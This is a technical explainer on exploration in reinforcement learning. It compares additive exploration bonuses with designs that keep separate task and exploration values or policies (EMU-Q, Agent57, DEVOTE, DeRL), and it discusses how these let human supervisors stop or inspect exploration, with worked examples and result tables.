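# Controlling and inspecting exploration in reinforcement learning, and what this offers human oversight

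## Exploration, exploitation and what it means to control them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models. An agent that only repeats what has worked so far can miss something better, so it must also explore, which means sometimes choosing an action to learn about it even though another currently has a higher expected reward. The opposite is exploitation, which means taking the action with the highest expected reward on current estimates.

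Exploration is also the part of learning in which the agent's behaviour is hardest to predict. A robot that explores may drive into a cupboard or off a ledge. Its supervisors therefore have a practical reason to want to know how much of its behaviour is exploration, and to be able to increase, reduce or stop it. Whether they can depends largely on where the learning algorithm keeps the incentive to explore.

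### The learning loop

As an example, a delivery robot starts each run in a hall. Its position is the state, and its possible moves are the actions. From the hall, it can deliver a parcel to a near desk, which earns a reward of 2 and ends the run, or take a corridor to a storeroom, which earns nothing. From the storeroom, it can go on to a far desk, which earns 10 and ends the run, or return to the hall, which earns nothing. These rewards define the job and are called the task reward, or in many papers the external or extrinsic reward. A policy is the rule that picks an action, or assigns a probability to each action, in every state. A trajectory is the record of states, actions and rewards from one run.

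The agent's objective is the discounted return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, the far desk is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 to a robot in the hall, and the near desk is worth 2. The robot does not know these numbers at the start and has to estimate them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the value of a state as the return an agent can expect from there under its policy, and then extends the idea to Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. Under the best policy these values satisfy the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, turns that equation into a correction after every move:

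Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the update closes. If α is 0.5 and every estimate starts at zero, the value of going on from the storeroom rises to 5 after the robot's first trip to the far desk. The value of the corridor stays at zero, because the robot updated it one move earlier, when the storeroom's value was still zero. On the second trip the corridor's value rises to 2.25, half of 0.9 × 5. Reward spreads backwards through the stored estimates in this way, and so does anything else that engineers add to the reward.

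Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy, whatever moves the robot made, because its update takes a maximum. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, classes it as off-policy for this reason. An on-policy method such as SARSA uses the value of the action the current policy takes next, even if that action is a mistake. If the robot picks its move at random a fifth of the time, the off-policy value of the corridor settles at 9, while the on-policy value settles at about 8.75 because some trips turn back at the storeroom. Off-policy learning lets engineers gather data with one policy, called the behaviour policy, and use it to learn about another.

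### Ordinary ways to explore

Suppose the robot's first delivery goes to the near desk. That desk now has a positive estimate and the corridor still has an estimate of zero. A robot that always chooses the option with the highest estimate will therefore never enter the corridor, and more training of the same kind will not help.

The simplest remedy is ε-greedy selection, in which the robot moves at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Softmax, or Boltzmann, selection makes actions with higher estimates more likely by giving each a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the estimate and T is a temperature. With estimates of 2 for the desk and 0 for the corridor, the robot chooses the corridor 12% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 45% of the time at a temperature of 10. Both settings are easy to control because they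 only affect how the robot chooses an action and, under off-policy learning, add nothing to the stored values. An engineer who sets ε to zero therefore gets a greedy robot on the next move.

Szita and Lőrincz (2008) warn in *The many faces of optimism* that exploration time under either method may grow exponentially with the number of states. If the robot had to choose correctly between two doors at ten successive junctions, and a wrong door ended the run, random choice would succeed about once in 1,024 runs. With twenty junctions it would succeed about once in a million.

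Many researchers therefore reward exploration directly. In the additive bonus design the agent learns from a total reward

r + κrᵉ

where r is the task reward, rᵉ is an exploration reward that the agent computes for itself (papers often say intrinsic reward), and κ is the exploration weight. Notation varies: *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the same formula with β in place of κ, and other papers use λ or ξ.

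The exploration reward can be based on how often the agent has visited a state. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual form, 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. The reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. An agent that sees camera images rarely encounters exactly the same state twice, so designers use pseudo-counts instead, which a statistical model estimates from similar observations.

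Prediction error is another measure. The agent trains a model to predict the next state and earns a reward equal to the model's error, which shrinks as the model improves. This works badly when events are random. A television showing static never becomes predictable, so the agent keeps earning reward for watching it, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. The intrinsic curiosity module addresses this by predicting only learned features that the agent's own actions can affect. Instead of predicting the next state, random network distillation trains one network to imitate the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network, because imitation is poor for unfamiliar states.

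A large exploration reward is weak evidence that an agent is learning, and a supervisor who treats a rising bonus as rising knowledge could be badly wrong. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct a machine whose alarm either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display dark. Play mode doesn't reveal this, but the display keeps responding to button presses with digits and colours, according to a random rule that the agent already knows. When the paper's count bonus is summed over 64 steps or more, every reward-maximising policy chooses play mode, because the active display keeps supplying less common observations. The proof concerns exact optima in a purpose-built environment,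 and the paper also sets out conditions under which existing bonuses do succeed.

### Why an additive bonus resists control

The additive design trains one value function on the sum of both rewards. Suppose the hall also has an empty cupboard that ends the run and gives no task reward, and κ is 20. The robot has made a hundred deliveries to the near desk, has entered the cupboard three times and has never tried the corridor. Its estimate for the near desk is about 4, with 2 from the delivery and 2 from what remains of the bonus. The three cupboard visits earned bonuses of 20, 14.1 and 11.5, which leaves the cupboard with an estimate of about 11.8.

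An engineer now sets κ to zero. The robot drives into the cupboard again, because the cupboard's estimate of 11.8 exceeds the near desk's 4. That visit yields no reward and halves the estimate to 5.9, still above 4, so the robot makes one more trip to the cupboard before choosing the near desk. If the engineer also stops all learning when setting κ to zero, the estimate stays at 11.8 and the robot enters the cupboard on every run.

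Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, observed this persistence on Cliff Walking, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling off a ledge. After 30 episodes, they set the exploration weight to zero and stopped model learning. The additive agent's returns, averaged over 100 runs, dropped dramatically. Because learning also stopped, the test shows only what the values contained at the moment of the switch. An additive agent that kept learning might have gradually removed the old bonuses from its values. Morere and Ramos add that one cannot be sure an additive agent is purely exploiting, since part of the bonus remains encoded in Q.

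Letting the bonus fade by itself is slow. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the learned policy stays biased as long as the bonus is above zero. They gave agents 20 episodes of skilled demonstrations in a 40-by-40 grid with one goal. An ordinary Q-learning agent converged quickly on the best route, while the agent with the bonus kept exploring. Fading the bonus faster also has a drawback, because the theory that guarantees eventual convergence requires larger bonuses than practitioners use and a decay slower than 1/N. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that a bonus should shrink to zero once the agent understands the local dynamics, which requires a measure that can distinguish the agent's ignorance from randomness in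 the environment.

The learning target also keeps moving. The same step into the same cupboard gave a reward of 20, then 14.1, then 11.5, but the standard guarantees for value learning assume that an action's reward distribution stays fixed. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, attribute the problem to the agent not observing the visit counts that determine the reward. Bonuses from a learned model have the same problem, since the model's weights change during training. The paper's solution is to include the counts, or a summary of them, in the agent's state, which makes the bonus a fixed function of what the agent observes. This steadies the target, but one policy still learns from the combined reward, so task and exploration stay mixed.

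In practice, the instability makes these agents hard to tune. Schäfer and colleagues found that a large weight on the bonus can distort training, while a small one may fail to produce exploration. Similar problems arise when the bonus decays too slowly or too fast. The settings that work differ from task to task. A supervisor who changes κ on such an agent cannot easily predict the result.

A change to the exploration weight κ can also be slow to take effect. Many off-policy agents train repeatedly on a replay buffer, a store of past moves and their rewards. In the common recipe that Whitney and colleagues describe, the algorithm computes the exploration bonus when the agent makes a move, adds it to the task reward and stores the total. After an engineer changes κ, the agent therefore learns from a mixture of totals computed with the old and new weights. An engineer who had logged the two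 rewards separately could recompute the totals, but the agent would then have to relearn its values from the whole dataset. If the agent instead keeps a task value Q and an exploration value U separate and combines them only when it chooses an action, a change in κ takes effect immediately, as Szita and Lőrincz noted.

### The controls and the needs of oversight

Morere and Ramos claim that a design of that kind gives the experimenter three controls. The experimenter can change the weight κ during training, raising it when the agent has settled on a poor solution or lowering it as the task becomes familiar. They can stop exploration at any point by setting κ to zero. They can also generate trajectories using exploration value alone, to see where the agent would go if only discovery counted, or task value alone, to see how well it performs the task. Training for language models offers looser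 counterparts, such as limits on policy entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words.

Stopping exploration is easily confused with freezing the agent or halting its actions. A robot with κ at zero still drives and still updates its estimates from task rewards. Freezing the agent stops all updates to its parameters but not its behaviour, so a frozen robot that uses ε-greedy selection still makes random moves. Halting its actions stops the wheels, but a training process can still change the policy from the replay buffer. A supervisor who wants the robot to stay out of the cupboard needs to know which of the three a switch performs.

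*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for a human supervisor to be effective: causal power over the system, epistemic access to the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The last two belong to the person, and no setting on an agent can supply them. Causal power and epistemic access, however, depend heavily on the machine. If an agent acts quickly and keeps learning, the supervisor has both only when they can see its behaviour, have the authority to decide, have time to act, and can intervene with lasting effect.

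An overseer needs more information than a video of the robot provides. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists the system's state, the possible interventions and their consequences among the things an overseer must know. For an exploring agent, this includes whether a strange move was an experiment or the agent's best attempt at the task, since the two call for different responses.

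Authority means that the supervisor's decision can change the outcome. In a study described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crash felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had a choice. This suggests that a supervisor who can only watch may also feel less able to understand. However, the finding is about how people perceived their role, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they would perform it.

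Whether a supervisor can intervene in time depends on how fast the agent acts and how much harm a mistake does. A supervisor who reviews trajectories every evening can correct the next day's exploration, but is too late to prevent a fall from the ledge that morning. Whether the intervention has a lasting effect depends on what the agent has stored and what else can change its settings. The additive robot still returns to the cupboard after its weight has gone to zero, and an agent with separate values will start exploring again as soon as an automatic schedule raises κ.

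## Learning separate values for task reward and exploration

The additive robot went back to the cupboard because a single estimate held both the task reward and the leftover bonus. Szita and Lőrincz (2008) described a remedy in which the agent learns the two values separately and combines them only when it picks an action. Setting κ to zero then switches exploration off at once. The task value can also settle even if the exploration value never does.

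### Early versions of the split

Szita and Lőrincz made these points briefly in their literature review. They then built the separation, which they credit to earlier work, into an algorithm called the optimistic initial model. The agent counts the outcomes of each action in each state and plans with the resulting model of its environment. Before training starts, the designer adds an imaginary state to the model, the "Garden of Eden", where the agent would collect a very large reward on every step forever. The counts begin as if every action in every state had led there once. After one real trial of an action, the modelled probability of reaching the Garden is one half, and after nine trials it is one tenth, so the action becomes less attractive as the agent gains experience with it. The algorithm adds imaginary rewards to the exploration value and real rewards to the task value.

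Designers have long made agents explore by starting all value estimates too high, so that untried actions look better than tried ones, but an estimate that starts far too high takes a long time to come down. Separate values solve this problem because the task value never includes the imaginary reward, so the designer can make that reward as large as they like. In a 50-by-50 maze with two decoy goals worth half as much as the real one, the algorithm needed about 31,000 steps to come within 0.2% of the best policy, and did so in all 20 runs. The most reliable competitor needed about 66,000 steps and succeeded in 18 runs. However, the algorithm always sets κ, the weight on the exploration value, to one, so these runs measure how fast it learns but don't test the effect of changing κ.

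The optimistic initial model needs a model of the environment. Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein (2018), in *DORA The Explorer*, found a way to learn exploration values without one. Their agent learns about a second copy of its task in which every reward is zero. The true value of every action in this copy is zero, but the agent's estimates, called E-values, start at 1 and come down only with experience. An E-value that is still close to 1 marks an action whose consequences the agent has barely tried. The update follows SARSA, the on-policy rule:

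E(s, a) ← (1 − α) E(s, a) + αγ_E E(s′, a′)

If the discount γ_E is zero, each visit multiplies E by 1 − α. With α at 0.1, E is 0.9 after one visit and 0.35 after ten, and its logarithm to base 1 − α equals the number of visits. With a positive discount, E falls more slowly for actions that lead to many untried states. A corridor with twenty unopened doors therefore keeps a high E-value after several trips, though it would be familiar by a simple visit count.

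Choshen and colleagues used E-values in two ways. In small test environments, they combined E with Q when choosing an action, which is close to the split design. On a long bridge, a standard test in which the agent must keep going in one direction, these agents learned accurate values sooner than agents that used ordinary visit counts. On the Atari game Freeway, they instead converted E into a bonus and added it to the reward, which puts exploration back into Q. Morere and Ramos class DORA as an additive method in their experiments, but note that their own framework reproduces DORA's exploration values when every exploration reward is zero.

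### Deriving the balanced value

Morere and Ramos treat exploration as an objective in its own right. They borrow from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent receives several rewards at once and learns a value function for each. Their starting point is the balanced return D, the total that an agent with policy π can expect after taking action a in state s:

D(s, a) = E[ Σ γⁱ (rᵢ + κrᵉᵢ) ]

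E[…] now stands for an expected value and i counts the steps. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and κ is a constant, so the expression splits in two:

D(s, a) = E[ Σ γⁱ rᵢ ] + κ E[ Σ γⁱ rᵉᵢ ] = Q(s, a) + κU(s, a)

Taking the first reward out of each sum gives a Bellman equation for each value:

Q(s, a) = E[r] + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

U(s, a) = E[rᵉ] + γ E[U(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action that the policy takes in the next state. The agent then chooses the action with the highest balanced value:

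π(s) = argmax [ Q(s, a) + κU(s, a) ]

Like the task value, the exploration value takes future steps into account. A familiar hallway can have a high U because it leads to rooms the agent has never entered. When γ is zero, only the immediate step counts, and the rule becomes the upper confidence bound used in bandit problems. In these problems, a gambler choosing between slot machines scores each machine by its average payout plus a term for how uncertain that average is.

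### A worked choice

Morere and Ramos keep exploration rewards at or below zero. Familiar actions build up negative exploration values, while an untried action stays at zero, the highest value available. Suppose in some state a familiar action A has a task value Q = 0.8 and an exploration value U = −3, and a less familiar action B has Q = 0.5 and U = −1.

| κ | Balanced value of A | Balanced value of B | Choice |
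|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | tie |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | B |
| 1 | −2.20 | −0.50 | B |

The agent switches to B when κ times the gap in exploration value exceeds the gap in task value. Here those gaps are 2 and 0.3, so the threshold is κ = 0.15. The threshold is different in every state and changes as the agent learns. An engineer therefore cannot tell from κ how much the agent explores, and a κ of 0.2 does not mean that a fifth of its moves are exploratory.

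An additive agent trained at κ = 0.2 on the same rewards and the same policy would store only the sums, 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B. If the engineer sets κ to zero, the agent with separate values compares 0.8 with 0.5 and takes A on its next move, while the additive agent still compares 0.2 with 0.3 and takes B. The engineer also can't work out the task values from the stored sums, because a sum of 0.3 could equally come from a task value of 0.3 and an exploration value of zero.

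In one pass through the algorithm at κ = 0.2, the agent computes the balanced value of each action and picks B. It takes B, observes the next state and a task reward of, say, zero, and stores the move. It then computes an exploration reward. If the design gives 0 for a first visit and −1 for every repeat, and this visit is a repeat, that reward is −1. The agent updates Q with the task reward and U with the exploration reward. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the next action has a task value of 0.6 and an exploration value of −2. Then Q for B rises from 0.5 to 0.504, and U for B falls from −1 to −1.18. The balanced value of B is now about 0.27, still above A's 0.2. If nothing else changes, it drops to 0.19 after four such visits in total, and the agent goes back to A.

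Any learning algorithm that estimates values can perform the two updates, and any of the usual novelty measures can supply rᵉ. The method also requires storing and training a second value function.

Stopping exploration makes the agent's behaviour purely exploitative, because setting κ to zero removes U from the choice of action and leaves only Q. Morere and Ramos write "purely exploratory behaviour" in their introduction, but this must be a slip. In their stopping tests, the agent's returns jump when exploration stops because it is then only doing the task.

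### Which policy the task value assumes

The exploration weight can still affect Q indirectly, because both Bellman equations use the next action a′, and the policy that picks a′ depends on κU.

Suppose the delivery robot has learned that the far desk gives a reward of 10. The storeroom has a side room that the robot has rarely entered, which gives no reward and ends the run. While κ is high, the robot turns into the side room whenever it reaches the storeroom. If the update for Q uses the action the robot would take, the corridor's task value is 0.9 × 0 = 0. If an engineer then sets κ to zero, the robot goes to the near desk for a reward of 2. If the update instead uses the best task action, as standard Q-learning does, the corridor's task value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the robot goes to the far desk.

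Q contains no bonus in either case. The zero correctly estimates the task reward that follows from the corridor under a policy that explores, but the robot no longer follows that policy once κ is zero.

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, prove a result that makes the issue precise. Let both values use the same target policy, the one that maximises their weighted sum. Adding the update for Q to κ times the update for U gives

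r + κrᵉ + γP(Q + κU)

where P averages over the next state and the action that the shared policy takes there. This is exactly the Bellman update for the summed reward, so Q + κU converges to the value function that an ideal additive agent would have learned. At a fixed κ, then, splitting the values leaves the ideal behaviour unchanged. The result also means that a pair of values learned in this way belongs to one particular κ, and Badia and colleagues note that the agent must learn its values for each mixture.

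Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, avoid the problem by computing the target for the task value with actions from a policy that pursues only the task. They argue that the exploring policy would distort the estimate. Morere and Ramos used Q-learning for their small tabular experiments, but their method for robots computes the target with the balanced policy's next action. Setting κ to zero in such an agent removes the preference for novelty immediately, but the agent may need further learning before its task values describe the new policy. If an engineer freezes the agent at the same time, that learning cannot happen.

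### EMU-Q

A robot's joint angles, speeds and motor commands vary continuously, so a table of visit counts doesn't work. *Bayesian RL for Goal-Only Rewards* (Morere and Ramos, 2018) proposed EMU-Q (exploring by minimising the uncertainty of Q-values) for tasks that give a reward only when the agent reaches the goal. EMU-Q learns separate values for task reward and exploration in problems with continuous states and actions.

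The exploration reward comes from the agent's uncertainty about its own task values. After a move to state s′, the agent averages the variance of its estimate of Q over the actions possible there and subtracts the largest variance the model allows:

rᵉ = average over a′ of Var[Q(s′, a′)] − V_max

The reward is close to zero in an unfamiliar state and close to −V_max in a thoroughly explored one. Because a new agent estimates U as zero everywhere, untried regions look more attractive than tried ones.

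To have a variance at all, the agent needs a model that estimates its own uncertainty. EMU-Q uses Bayesian linear regression. Ordinary linear regression finds a single best set of weights, whereas the Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution over the weights and narrows it as data arrive. The agent describes each state and action by a list of M numbers, the features φ, and estimates Q as φᵀm_Q, where m_Q holds the mean weights. The estimates follow from three equations:

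S = (αI + βΦᵀΦ)⁻¹

m_Q = βSΦᵀ(r + γQ′)

m_U = βSΦᵀ(rᵉ + γU′)

Φ stacks the features of all the moves so far, r and rᵉ list their rewards, and Q′ and U′ list the values of the actions that follow. α sets how strongly the weights are assumed to start near zero (it is not the learning rate here), and β sets how precise the designer assumes the targets to be. S is the covariance matrix of the weights, and the variance of Q for a given move is φᵀSφ plus a constant.

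S depends only on which states and actions the agent has tried, not on either kind of reward, so Q and U can share it and the agent needs to maintain only one matrix. For the same reason, the "uncertainty of Q" in EMU-Q is a smoothed record of visits. In the simplest case, with a single feature that always equals 1, α = 0.01 and β = 1, S drops from 100 to 0.99 after one visit and to 0.1 after ten, whether the rewards were steady or erratic.

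The agent therefore does not keep exploring an action indefinitely just because its payoff is random. This avoids one form of the noisy-TV problem, although a screen that kept producing unfamiliar images would still count as new. However, the agent cannot distinguish familiar states whose rewards it predicts well from those whose rewards it predicts badly.

The features determine how far a visit's effect spreads. EMU-Q uses random Fourier features, which are cosines and sines of the state and action at frequencies drawn at random once, before training. The dot product of two state-action pairs' features approximates a kernel, a similarity score near 1 for pairs that are close together and near 0 for pairs that are far apart. A visit therefore lowers the uncertainty nearby and leaves distant regions almost unchanged. The designer doesn't have to invent features for each task but must choose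 a length scale, which sets what counts as near. If the length scale is too large, the agent will treat places it has never been as already explored.

Recomputing S from scratch after every move would mean inverting an M-by-M matrix, which takes on the order of M³ operations. A standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, updates the existing matrix instead:

S ← S − β (Sφ)(φᵀS) / (1 + βφᵀSφ)

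This takes on the order of M² operations. With 500 features, that is roughly 250,000 instead of 125 million, and the number does not grow as the agent gathers data. At the end of each episode, EMU-Q also recalculates the exploration rewards of stored moves with the current variances and repeats the regressions until the weights stop changing. Morere and Ramos call this step optional but say it greatly speeds up convergence. It adds work not counted in the M² figure, but it replaces outdated exploration rewards, which an agent that stores only summed rewards cannot do.

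The 2018 version let U have its own discount factor. If the two discounts differ, or if κ changes during a run, Q + κU is no longer the expected return from any single summed reward, so the derivation above does not strictly hold. The agent can still use Q + κU to choose actions, and both discounts were 0.99 in the 2018 benchmark.

### Goal-finding experiments

The simplest test was a chain of N states with a reward only at the far end. Moving left always succeeds, while moving right fails with probability 1/N, which takes the agent a step back. Morere and Ramos ran each chain length 30 times and found that the number of steps needed to find the goal grew exponentially with length under ε-greedy exploration but linearly under EMU-Q. In a second version with ten states, they added penalties of −1 at the states before the goal, which push an agent onward. As the penalties became more frequent,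 ε-greedy exploration improved until it matched EMU-Q, whose performance hardly changed, so directed exploration was most useful where the task reward gave the least guidance.

They then compared methods on seven simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for certain failures such as a crash, and nothing otherwise. Each method had 20 runs per task, with up to 100 episodes per run and 500 steps per episode. The competitors were VIME, which rewards an agent for information about how its environment works, and DORA, which they ran with the continuous actions divided into discrete ones. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent found the goal and the average number of episodes it took in those runs.

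| Task | EMU-Q | VIME | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SinglePendulum | 100%, 1.80 | 95%, 2.05 | 35%, 3.00 |
| MountainCar | 100%, 2.95 | 65%, 5.08 | 0% |
| DoublePendulum | 100%, 1.10 | 90%, 3.61 | 0% |
| CartpoleSwingup | 90%, 12.40 | 65%, 3.23 | 35%, 48.71 |
| LunarLander | 100%, 28.75 | 75%, 4.47 | 30%, 35.17 |
| Reacher | 100%, 19.70 | 95%, 3.68 | 35%, 1.00 |
| Hopper | 60%, 52.85 | 40%, 5.62 | 20%, 30.50 |

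EMU-Q found the goal in more runs than either competitor on every task. On the last four tasks, though, VIME's successful runs reached it much sooner. Part of that lead comes from leaving out failed runs. If each failed run counts as 100 episodes, which is fewer than it would really have needed, EMU-Q leads on CartpoleSwingup, averaging about 21 episodes to VIME's 37, and the two are level on LunarLander at about 28 or 29. VIME still leads on Hopper, with about 62 episodes to EMU-Q's 72, and on Reacher, with about 8.5 to 20. Reacher and Hopper have the most state dimensions of the seven tasks, 11 each. Morere and Ramos themselves wrote in 2018 that EMU-Q excels in smaller domains.

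The table is also weak evidence about the effect of separating the values. Besides keeping two values, EMU-Q differs from VIME in its learning algorithm and exploration reward, so its success could come from any of these. DORA ran with discretised actions, which may have hurt its results. A fairer comparison keeps the learning algorithm and exploration reward fixed and changes only where the agent combines exploration with task reward. Morere and Ramos did this in two small grid worlds, Cliff Walking and Taxi, where they also tested stopping exploration and reducing κ over time.

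In the most realistic task, a simulated Jaco robot arm had four joints locked to represent damage, which made the usual formulas for positioning the hand useless. The agent observed only the configuration of the joints and had 50 steps to bring the fingertips to a random target, with a reward of 1 for success. Over 10 runs, EMU-Q with 600 features learned to reach the target more consistently than a Q-learning agent with the same kind of features and ε-greedy exploration. The experiment shows that directed exploration can help a robot recover from damage, but it does not test the controls over exploration, because κ stayed at 0.1 and the comparison did not include an additive agent.

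Morere and Ramos did not test the design with large neural networks, and they left policy-gradient methods, which train a policy directly, to future work. No human overseer took part in their experiments. Fixed settings or automatic rules determined κ, so the results cannot show whether a person watching the agent would know when to change it.

### Neural networks and other learners

Badia and colleagues later used neural networks to learn separate values in Agent57, the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games of a widely used Atari collection. They proved that one combined value and two separate ones have the same ideal solution, but found that networks learn the two versions very differently.

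The Agent57 researchers tested separate networks in an empty 15-by-15 room containing one coin. Picking up the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the best task policy walks straight to the coin, while the best exploring policy avoids it and visits the rest of the room. An earlier agent, Never Give Up, trained a single network to represent a family of policies with different exploration weights. As the researchers raised the largest weight, even the policy with a weight of zero struggled to collect the coin, because the network had to represent values of very different sizes. Using one network for task values and another for exploration values made the agent far more robust to this change. On ten difficult Atari games, removing the separate networks from Agent57 lowered its performance by more than 20%. An engineer who relies on the κ = 0 setting of a single shared network therefore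 risks getting a policy that does the task poorly, a risk that small tables of values don't have.

Keeping exploration out of the task value takes care, even when the designer intends it. Diaz-Bone and colleagues measure uncertainty by adding a fixed random function to a trainable network. The network learns to cancel the random function on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the randomness remains, which indicates uncertainty. They found that under ordinary training the random function behaves like noise in the reward and destabilises the value estimates. Their agent, DEVOTE, therefore trains one network on the task reward alone, another to cancel the random function, and a third to carry uncertainty back from later states. Networks trained on a constantly changing exploration target also gradually lose their ability to adapt, so DEVOTE regularly moves the exploration networks part of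 the way back towards random starting values. Because the networks are separate, this doesn't erase what the agent has learned about the task.

Keeping the two values separate is harder with policy-gradient methods. In *Bayesian Curiosity for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Blau, Ott and Ramos (2019) say EMU-Q works well when actions and observations have few dimensions. They wanted a method that could also handle camera images and work with any learning algorithm, including policy gradients. Their method adds the exploration reward to the task reward before learning, so it can be used more widely but doesn't learn a separate task value.

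*Adventurer* (2025) keeps more of the separation. Its agent estimates two advantages for each action, one for task reward and one for exploration reward. Each measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. The agent trains its policy on their weighted sum using PPO, a common policy-gradient method. This makes the exploration weight easier to adjust, but past updates have already shaped the policy network. Setting the weight to zero changes the next update but not the current policy, so the agent keeps exploring until further training changes its behavior.

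The policy that gathers data in DEVOTE has the same limitation, because it is also a network trained on the weighted sum. But DEVOTE trains another policy on the task value alone, and an engineer can run that one instead to stop exploration at once.

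## Training separate policies for exploring and for doing the task

Several designs build the whole agent around a separate task policy like DEVOTE's. An exploration policy gathers informative data, and the task policy learns to earn task reward. The task policy never trains on the exploration bonus, so the exploration policy can pursue novelty freely. However, the task policy may have to learn from experience that a different policy collected, which neural networks often do badly.

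The use of separate policies for exploring and for doing the task predates deep learning. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced E³, short for "explicit explore or exploit". It divides states into known ones, which the agent has visited often enough to model accurately, and unknown ones. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a later version in which the agent, from a known state, computes an exploration policy that reaches an unknown state quickly and an exploitation policy that earns close to the best reward available among the known states. The agent follows the exploration policy if it is likely enough to reach an unknown state within a set number of steps, and the exploitation policy otherwise. Only one policy acts at a time, so anyone who can see which one is running knows whether an action is exploratory.

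Kearns and Singh proved that the number of actions E³ needs to get close to the best return grows only polynomially with the number of states. An agent that sees camera images has far too many states to sort into known and unknown. Henaff (2019), in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, kept the separate phases but replaced the list of known states with a set of models of the environment. The agent explores where the models' predictions disagree.

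### DeRL

Schäfer and colleagues call their design decoupled reinforcement learning (DeRL). During training, only the exploration policy acts, and it learns from r + κrᵉ, like any additive agent. The algorithm stores each move with the task reward alone, and at regular intervals it trains the task policy on the stored moves. The task policy acts only in test runs, and engineers can run it by itself at any time. The exploration policy has all the weaknesses of an additive agent, but engineers don't rely on it to do the task.

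In one version, the task policy learns by an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates values. Such methods normally learn from the policy's own actions, so DeRL corrects for the mismatch with importance weights:

ρ = π_task(a|s) / π_explore(a|s)

Importance sampling weights each recorded action by the probability that the task policy would take it, divided by the probability that the exploration policy gave it. Suppose the delivery robot's exploration policy waits at a desk 5% of the time and moves on 95% of the time, while its task policy would do each half the time. Each recorded wait then gets a weight of 10, and each recorded move gets a weight of about 0.5.

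The other version uses a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates task values with a neural network. Q-learning is off-policy, so in theory this version needs no importance weights. It reuses data from a replay buffer, whereas the actor-critic version trains on each batch only once.

Schäfer and colleagues tested both versions in two small environments. In DeepSea, the agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. It must go right every time to reach a goal worth 1, and each move right carries a small penalty. In Hallway, the agent receives 1 for reaching a goal and another 1 for every ten steps it stays there, with a penalty of 0.01 for each step it moves right or stays. Some hallways continue past the goal, so the exploration reward draws the agent away from where it should stay.

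They first tried nine values of κ, from 0.01 to 100, on a small version of each environment. On DeepSea, DeRL's DQN version and one of its two actor-critic versions came close to the best possible return at almost every κ. The additive agents and DeRL's other actor-critic version, which used PPO, were more sensitive to κ, especially to large values. On Hallway, no agent learned much when κ was very small or very large, and DeRL's actor-critic versions were only slightly more robust than the additive agents. Separating the policies keeps the bonus out of the task policy's objective, but a badly chosen κ can still produce data from which the task policy learns little.

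The table gives returns averaged over 100,000 training episodes and five runs, for the best agent of each type. "Hallway 20-0" means the goal is 20 cells away with no cells beyond it.

| Task | Additive bonus | DeRL, actor-critic | DeRL, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DeepSea 14 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| DeepSea 20 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSea 24 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
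| DeepSea 30 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Hallway 10-0 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.09 |
| Hallway 10-10 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Hallway 20-0 | 0.70 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Hallway 20-20 | 0.78 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| Hallway 30-0 | 1.16 | 0.55 | −0.17 |
| Hallway 30-30 | 0.64 | 0.97 | −0.10 |

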